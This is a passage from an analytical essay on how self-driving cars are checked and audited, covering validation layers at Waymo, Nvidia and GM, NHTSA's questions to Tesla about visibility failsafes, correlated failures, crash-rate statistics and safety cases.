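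The fallback doesn't have to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks made while the system runs can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. Both the proposer and the fallback can therefore be learned models, as long as the check between them is sound.

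### Waymo, Nvidia and GM

Three companies describe versions of this design.

| Company | What proposes the path | What checks it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jointly trained modules | Separate "AI-based" layer | Physical limits, traffic laws, collision risk |
| Nvidia | End-to-end model | Parallel classical stack | Traffic rules, collision risk |
| GM | Learned generator that also receives readable tracks and maps | Guardrails on the path | Physics, drivable space, safety margins |

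Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a layer that monitors every path the driving system proposes and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo says the layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". A braking limit can be written as one readable line of arithmetic, but a judgement that a path risks a collision may come from a network that is as hard to interpret as the one it checks. Waymo doesn't specify which parts of the layer are learned, so an auditor can't assume that its decisions come with readable reasons.

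Nvidia's version is closer to the original Simplex. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA* describes an end-to-end stack for "core driving" and a parallel classical stack that adds redundancy and guardrails. Ksenia Se, who rode in the car for the newsletter Turing Post, gives an example from an interview with Nvidia's Ali Kani. If the end-to-end model found a gap in traffic and proposed a right turn at a red light, the classical stack would block the turn where a sign forbids it. The car has a driver-assistance system, so a person must also supervise it. Se notes that Nvidia's open Alpamayo models lack redundant safety mechanisms. Alpamayo 1.5 had no classical stack to intervene when false text made it hit a simulated pedestrian, so that result doesn't show what a production car would do.

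Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues in *Compound AI* that adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end model makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect and validate. GM's design therefore also has perception decoders, which turn the network's internal features into tracks of other road users and a map. The path generator receives learned embeddings as well as these readable outputs, so the readable outputs may not account for the path, as with Waymo's mixed interface. Agarwal claims that the design makes failures easier to attribute, but offers no test of this.

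Waymo makes the strongest claim for the design. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, says Waymo tried purely end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar" at the scale of its service. The claim deserves some weight because Waymo has far more driverless experience than most of its rivals. But neither the interview nor Waymo's own article defines the bar, names the systems that missed it or gives their results. Waymo cites its overall safety data, which cannot isolate the effect of the validation layer because the same cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps. Testing the same driving model with and without the layer would provide much better evidence. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo is promoting favour a company with its head start.

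### What an auditor can establish

Suppose a car with a classical validation layer is waiting at a red light where a sign forbids turning right. The learned model outputs a path that turns right, and the layer blocks it. A useful log would contain the proposed path, the rule, the sign and signal the layer registered, and the command the car carried out. An auditor could then apply the rule to those values and confirm that the layer enforced it.

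If the log also includes the proposals that the layer accepted, the auditor can check that no command broke the limit during the drive. This would be a stronger finding than most findings about an end-to-end model, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the network. But it does depend on the logged values being correct. If the layer recorded a red light as green, the log will still show that it applied the rule correctly.

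The log also doesn't record why the model proposed the turn. The model may have missed the sign, misread the signal or learned from drivers who turn illegally. To distinguish these possibilities, engineers still need altered replay and the other methods for finding causes in an end-to-end model.

Retraining is easier to audit with this design. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the model it protects. Engineers can also count rejected proposals to get early warning that a new version has got worse, at least in ways the mechanism covers. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the mechanism should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

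A learned validation layer needs a different kind of audit because it may have no rule that an auditor can apply by hand. The auditor has to find out how often the layer misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm. The American regulator has asked Tesla for this kind of evidence.

### Tesla's visibility failsafes

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in case EA26002, which concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. This degradation detection system relies on the driver as its fallback. It checks the quality of the input, whereas Waymo's layer checks the path.

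The letter names two updates to this system, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA wants the threshold at which it triggers and four counts:

- true positives, when it detected poor visibility that was really there
- false positives, when it raised a false alarm
- true negatives, when it correctly stayed silent
- false negatives, when it missed poor visibility

The agency also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, and requests ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. It asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. For the others, it asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, and how long the system then takes to alert the driver.

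Separate counts of misses and false alarms are necessary because overall accuracy reveals very little. Suppose visibility is poor in 1,000 of 100,000 minutes of driving. A failsafe that never triggers is right 99% of the time. One that catches 95% of the poor minutes and wrongly flags 2% of the clear ones misses 50 minutes and raises 1,980 false alarms. If engineers raise its threshold, it might flag only 0.2% of the clear minutes but catch only 80% of the poor ones. False alarms would then fall to 198, and misses would rise to 200.

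NHTSA next asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking or slowing related to visibility, and to describe any effect on missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A failsafe could detect fog correctly and still fail if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

The December 2025 letter asked for timelines of individual incidents, which Tesla's network may not be able to supply as separate steps. Tesla wouldn't need readable stages in the main network to report a failsafe's thresholds and error counts, but it would need a reliable record of when visibility was actually poor.

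NHTSA's engineering analysis, open since March 2026, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last investigative stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on August 12. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reply, recall or closure.

### When both parts miss the same thing

Suppose the driving model and the validation layer each miss 1 hazard in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each one's misses have a shared cause, such as a blinded camera, that defeats both at once. The shared cause accounts for 0.1% of hazards, and each part independently misses roughly another 0.9%. The probability that both miss is then about

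0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

or roughly 1 in 900. A small overlap has removed about nine tenths of the expected benefit.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards that both parts miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Improving the validation layer without removing the shared cause barely helps. If engineers cut the layer's remaining independent misses by a factor of ten, the rate only falls from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 990. It can't fall below 1 in 1,000 while the shared cause remains.

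Misses can also coincide without a single event that makes both parts fail, because some situations are harder for both. Suppose fog affects 1 in 50 hazards, and each part misses half the hazards in fog and none in clear weather. Each part still misses 1 in 100 hazards overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, a quarter of the hazards in fog get past both parts, which is 1 in 200 of all hazards.

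The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the programs vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 independently prepared versions of one program. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any estimate of such a system's reliability must include dependent errors.

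Some advocates of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment doesn't show that a second version is useless, and it gives no rate for cars. A validation layer also has a different task from the driving model, which should reduce some overlap. But two networks that learned from the same recordings may share more blind spots than programmers who worked apart. The question is current again for ordinary software too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, independence seems even less likely.

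Tesla's visibility cases suggest how a single cause can defeat both a driving system and its safety check. In the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The degradation detection system also missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. Both systems relied on the cameras, so the poor visibility that made the check necessary could also make it fail. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected only three of the nine crashes in the investigation.

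The other companies' designs could have milder versions of this weakness. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but has also said that the objects from its sensor encoder help check safety in the car. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the layer may approve a path that would hit her. GM's guardrails can use the same decoded tracks as the path generator. According to Se, Nvidia's classical stack detects signs itself, which could protect against an error in the end-to-end network but not against dirt on a camera that both use. Feeding radar or lidar directly into the validation layer would reduce the overlap more than adding a second network that uses the same camera images.

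Developers can measure the overlap without waiting for rare crashes by collecting several hundred dangerous proposals from the driving model and counting how many the validation layer accepts. With the numbers above, it should accept about 1% if the misses are independent and about 11% if a tenth of them share a cause. The proposals have to come from realistic conditions, including fog and glare, since errors planted in clear scenes would make the layer look better than it is. None of the three companies gives such a figure in its account.

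### Missing rules and false interventions

A validation layer can work perfectly and still approve a dangerous path if no rule covers the danger. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, driving past might break no traffic law and cause no collision. If the vision-language model fails to suggest turning around, a check on physical limits and traffic laws may not reject the path past the fire.

Waymo's school bus incidents raise a different doubt, because passing a bus with its stop arm out clearly violates a traffic rule. If the layer was already checking traffic laws, it may have received the wrong information about the bus, or its rules may not have covered the situation. Public accounts don't show which of these happened, or whether the layer was running at all. A log of its verdicts would probably be the quickest way to find out.

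The guarantee in Simplex also depends on a model of how the car moves. The car 30 metres from the lorry was recoverable because it could brake at 7 metres per second squared. On ice it might brake at only 2, and would then need 100 metres to stop. A safety layer that assumed a dry road would accept speeds from which the car couldn't stop in time on ice, but one that always assumed ice would require a 100-metre gap in ordinary traffic and intervene constantly.

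Even rare mistakes add up when a layer checks many proposals. A car that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour, so one false rejection per million checks would cause an unnecessary intervention about every 28 hours of driving. Se noticed occasional "ghost" braking in Nvidia's car, but the account doesn't show which stack caused it. Uber's car in Tempe had a one-second braking delay because the company feared such false alarms.

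A safety check that rejects a car's planned path also has to provide a safer alternative. A chatbot can refuse a request with little immediate danger, but a car still has to go somewhere, and neither Waymo nor GM describes what its car does next. Stopping is the obvious choice, but it can be dangerous. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. No public information connects that stop to a safety check. But a check that could only respond by braking could put a car in the same position, and its log would show that it had enforced every limit correctly.

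## Judging safety by outcomes and safety cases

If a car demonstrably injures fewer people than human drivers do, it may not matter whether anybody can read its intermediate outputs. This is the most serious objection to comparing designs by how well outsiders can audit them, and it rests on four premises:

1. The purpose of auditing a safety decision is to reduce harm.
2. Investigators can count harm without knowing how a system works inside.
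3. A system that has caused less harm than the alternative will continue to do so.
4. People should prefer the system that causes less harm, however unreadable it is.

It follows that auditors should count crashes and leave the internals to engineers.

Society already judges human drivers by how they drive. A driving examiner doesn't ask how a learner's brain recognises a stop sign. Insisting on readable stages could also lead to more deaths, if it meant choosing a pipeline that loses information over an end-to-end model that drives better. Delay can cause harm too. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

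Few people would disagree that less harm is better. The argument for judging safety by outcomes is weaker where it assumes that harm is easy to count, that a good safety record will continue, and that audits have no purpose besides reducing harm.

### How many miles are enough

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before their absence means much. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. If F is the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the benchmark, n has to be so large that a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a death:

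(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Safe cars can easily fail this test. A fleet with a fatality rate 80% below the benchmark would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Passing shows only that the cars are probably no worse than the average driver, and stronger claims require far more driving.

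| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate lies within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With about 5 billion miles, the study would detect a 20% reduction in deaths only half the time. Detecting a reduction in injuries takes much less driving because there are about 70 reported injuries for every death.

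### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to the distance in RAND's first calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. The calculation applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The benchmark also covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five areas.

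The results for more common outcomes are strong.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes the figures for human drivers from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against Waymo.

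The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, has independently checked part of this record. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places. Its rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS's figures are less favourable than Waymo's mainly because they include minor crashes. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's 82%. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

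Critics note that during the IIHS study Waymo's cars did not use freeways, where, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Quartz (2026) reports a related reservation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Another objection is that the cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, which answers most of this objection.

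The choice of benchmark matters because the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't readily calculate a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its data therefore show an improvement on current traffic, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

There is good evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than average drivers do on the streets it uses. But this record doesn't show that readable internals are unnecessary, since Waymo's cars have separate modules, a validation layer, lidar and remote staff who can advise them. IIHS found that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for a monolithic model.

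### Tesla's claims

Tesla's executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one with a human driver, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In a letter based largely on a Reuters investigation, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

The senators' main complaint is that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. It compared crashes in its own fleet in which an airbag deployed with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. If one in four towed vehicles had a deployed airbag, this method would make a fleet of average cars look four times safer than average. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older on average and has fewer modern safety features.

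The senators also question which crashes Tesla includes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, the crash would count under NHTSA's order but not in Tesla's figures. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it. The letter mentions multiple fatal crashes in which Tesla's automated system reportedly received no data.

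Each of these choices tends to make FSD look safer, but the letter doesn't give a corrected figure. Even a corrected figure would describe FSD with a supervising driver, who presumably prevents some of the crashes it would otherwise cause. The public numbers therefore don't show whether FSD is safer than a person driving the same car. NHTSA can't determine this from its crash reports either, because its order doesn't require companies to report their mileage.

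Counting harm depends on what a company records, and a simple count of failures may not be enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned path or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 checks and four errors, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log records only the total number of errors, an assessor can't tell the two kinds apart. Salako and Muhammad show that data this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use it conservatively.

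Outcomes also don't show whether an intervention was necessary. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, not braking might have been just as safe. Engineers have to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. So even an auditor who judges a safety monitor purely by results needs some of the car's internal records.

### What survives a software update

The mileage calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the software version that the claim is about. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a good accident record stops being valid statistical evidence as soon as anyone changes the code.

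Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks. Each version drives 20 million miles before it is replaced. Even if nobody dies in those miles, the result shows only that the version's fatality rate is below about 15 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. That limit is roughly 14 times the human benchmark.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that separating them would leave too little data for each release, and that researchers studying a safety technology routinely combine versions and even manufacturers. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far. But although Waymo has the best crash record, it doesn't rely on that record alone to approve a new release. It assesses the safety of each new release separately, through internal tests and acceptance criteria.

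Evidence from earlier versions still has some value. Bayesian methods combine an assessor's initial confidence with new results, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. As a rough illustration, an assessor might count each mile driven by earlier versions as a tenth of a mile. If the fleet has driven 250 million such miles and 20 million new ones, all without a death, the total would count as 45 million miles. The upper limit on the fatality rate would fall from 15 to 6.7 per 100 million miles.

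The result depends on the choice of one tenth, which somebody has to justify. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that existing frameworks for managing changes don't specify how much earlier judgements should influence the new claim. Evidence can also lose relevance when the software stays the same. The paper gives the example of a car that drives in one city through different seasons, some with more rain, darkness and glare than others.

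The same problem affects chatbots and their guard models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the parts of a language-model service that an assessment covers, including the model's weights, system prompt and filters, and the rules that route requests between models. A developer can change any of these without telling users, so a claim about reliability should name the version it covers and the changes that would require a new assessment.

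A pipeline may let its developer keep more of the old evidence after an update. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) that fixed interfaces let engineers check each module separately, then update one without rechecking the whole system. This works only if every module meets its specification.

Entanglement limits this saving, as the teddy bear caption showed. A planner's old test results remain useful only if the new perception module sends it the kinds of input that the tests covered.

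Ullrich and colleagues see a further limit to checking modules separately when the modules influence each other in both directions. When a car merges, its plan depends on what the driver in the next lane will do, and that driver's behaviour depends on the car's plan. To handle this, designers increasingly let the prediction and planning modules exchange information. Even if every value they exchange is permissible, the loop between them may still produce bad behaviour, which separate checks would miss.

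### How a safety case treats each design

Crash statistics can't show that a new release is safe, so developers also write safety cases. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and context. The developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the method, adds "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

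Take the claim that a car stops for a school bus with its stop arm out. The argument would look different for each design.

| Design | Smaller claims | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Perception reports the stop arm; the planner stops whenever it receives that report | Tests of each stage and of the whole car | One stage may change how well another works |
| Monolithic model | The training data include enough such buses; the car stops in representative tests | Data reviews, tests of the whole car, monitoring on the road | The car may have learned to stop for something that usually accompanies the bus |
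| End-to-end model with a validation layer | The layer rejects every path past the bus; the fallback stops safely | Tests of the layer and the fallback | The layer may miss the same buses as the model |

A safety case can therefore cover a monolithic model, but its argument needs a different structure from a pipeline's. Chen and colleagues, who include an employee of the self-driving company Wayve, divide theirs into setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. For each phase, they examine the people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment involved. The result may be as detailed as a pipeline's safety case, but an account of how engineers collected the training data does not show what the car detected on a particular drive.

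After an update, the developer has to find out which parts of the argument still hold. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) proposes doing this in two passes. The first identifies the parts of the old argument that the developer can reuse. The second works from the evidence back to the main claim to check which of the reused claims still have support. Retraining a monolithic model puts nearly all the evidence about its driving in doubt, though evidence about the brakes may still be valid.

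A safety case can also be a well-organised defence of a decision the developer has already made. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw up the diagrams just to document past decisions. Outsiders need a way to detect this, but Wagner says in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) that systematic methods for evaluating safety cases are underdeveloped. Wagner proposes tracing arguments to cases that experts have already reviewed, then assessing the quality of the evidence separately.

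### Hazard analysis of an end-to-end model

Engineers often use two older methods to find the dangers that a safety case has to address. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the parts of a system, how each could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) explains why both are difficult to apply to end-to-end models. The methods assume that a part either works or fails and that people can trace a cause to its effect. In a large neural network, a failure may be only a statistical deviation spread over many internal numbers, and a fault tree would normally show the whole model as one box.

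The researchers, who all work at Nvidia, examine a model's internals by dividing it into functional parts, such as an encoder and a path planner. They combined parts of two published research models into an example and listed eight ways it could fail. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the scores to set priorities.

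One of the two highest-ranked failures was a phantom pedestrian caused by reducing the model's numerical precision to save computing power. It scored 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. Adding a monitor for uncertain predictions lowered the detection score from 4 to 1 and the total to 63.

This reduction comes from expert judgements rather than an experiment, and the scores improve because the researchers assumed that the monitor makes the failure easy to detect. For all eight failures, they lowered only the detection score, and always to 1. An expert who expected the monitor to miss half of these phantoms would give a different total. The analysis is more useful as a list of what engineers should test. It also requires the developer to disclose the model's internal structure, so even this treatment of an end-to-end model isn't based on outcomes alone.

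The researchers also add a check that rejects physically impossible paths, and a component that chooses among the rest. In their fault tree, an accident then requires at least two failures instead of one. As with other validation layers, the benefit depends on whether those failures can share a cause.

### What the rules require

Several industry standards guide this work. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and requires evidence about individual software components. ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing breaks but the system isn't capable enough, for example when glare obscures a camera's view. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI and gives guidance on building safety arguments. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim.

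None of these standards requires a car to have separate perception and planning stages, but a pipeline developer will usually find it easier to produce evidence about components. Chen and colleagues add that end-to-end AI lacks validated standards, so a developer can't justify such a system just by following a standard.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as when the system switches on, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. A monolithic model can meet that requirement because the events describe the system's operation rather than its reasoning. The UN's vehicle forum has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

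The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. The Act details the minimum that logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-approval law, and its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation.

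The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for its listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties concern records, and the developer still chooses the architecture.

### Questions that outcomes leave open

Waymo's cars were in 9 crashes that injured cyclists, while average drivers would have had about 65. A cyclist injured in one of those 9 crashes could accept that the service makes cycling safer and still want to know whether the car detected them. Neither the comparison nor a safety case can be used to determine that, so someone has to examine the trace of the crash or replay it.

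Good outcomes are also weak evidence against rare, severe failures. The mileage calculation treats each mile as a separate trial, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. A faulty update could make thousands of cars misread an unusual junction on the same day, while a human driver who misreads it endangers only one car. Attackers could also deliberately manipulate the cars by looking for situations that ordinary driving rarely produces. Hundreds of millions of safe miles may include neither a faulty update of this kind nor an attack.

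In content moderation, people may not agree on what counts as a bad outcome. Investigators can usually agree that a crash happened, but the annotators of Hateful Memes agreed only moderately about which memes were hateful. A platform that reports a 1% error rate has to decide whose judgement counts as correct. If it uses its own moderators' judgement, the figure measures how often the filter disagrees with them. The teacher who posted the school gate photograph may be disputing the moderators' reading of "See you all on Monday". The Digital Services Act entitles her to a reason and an appeal, however low the error rate is.
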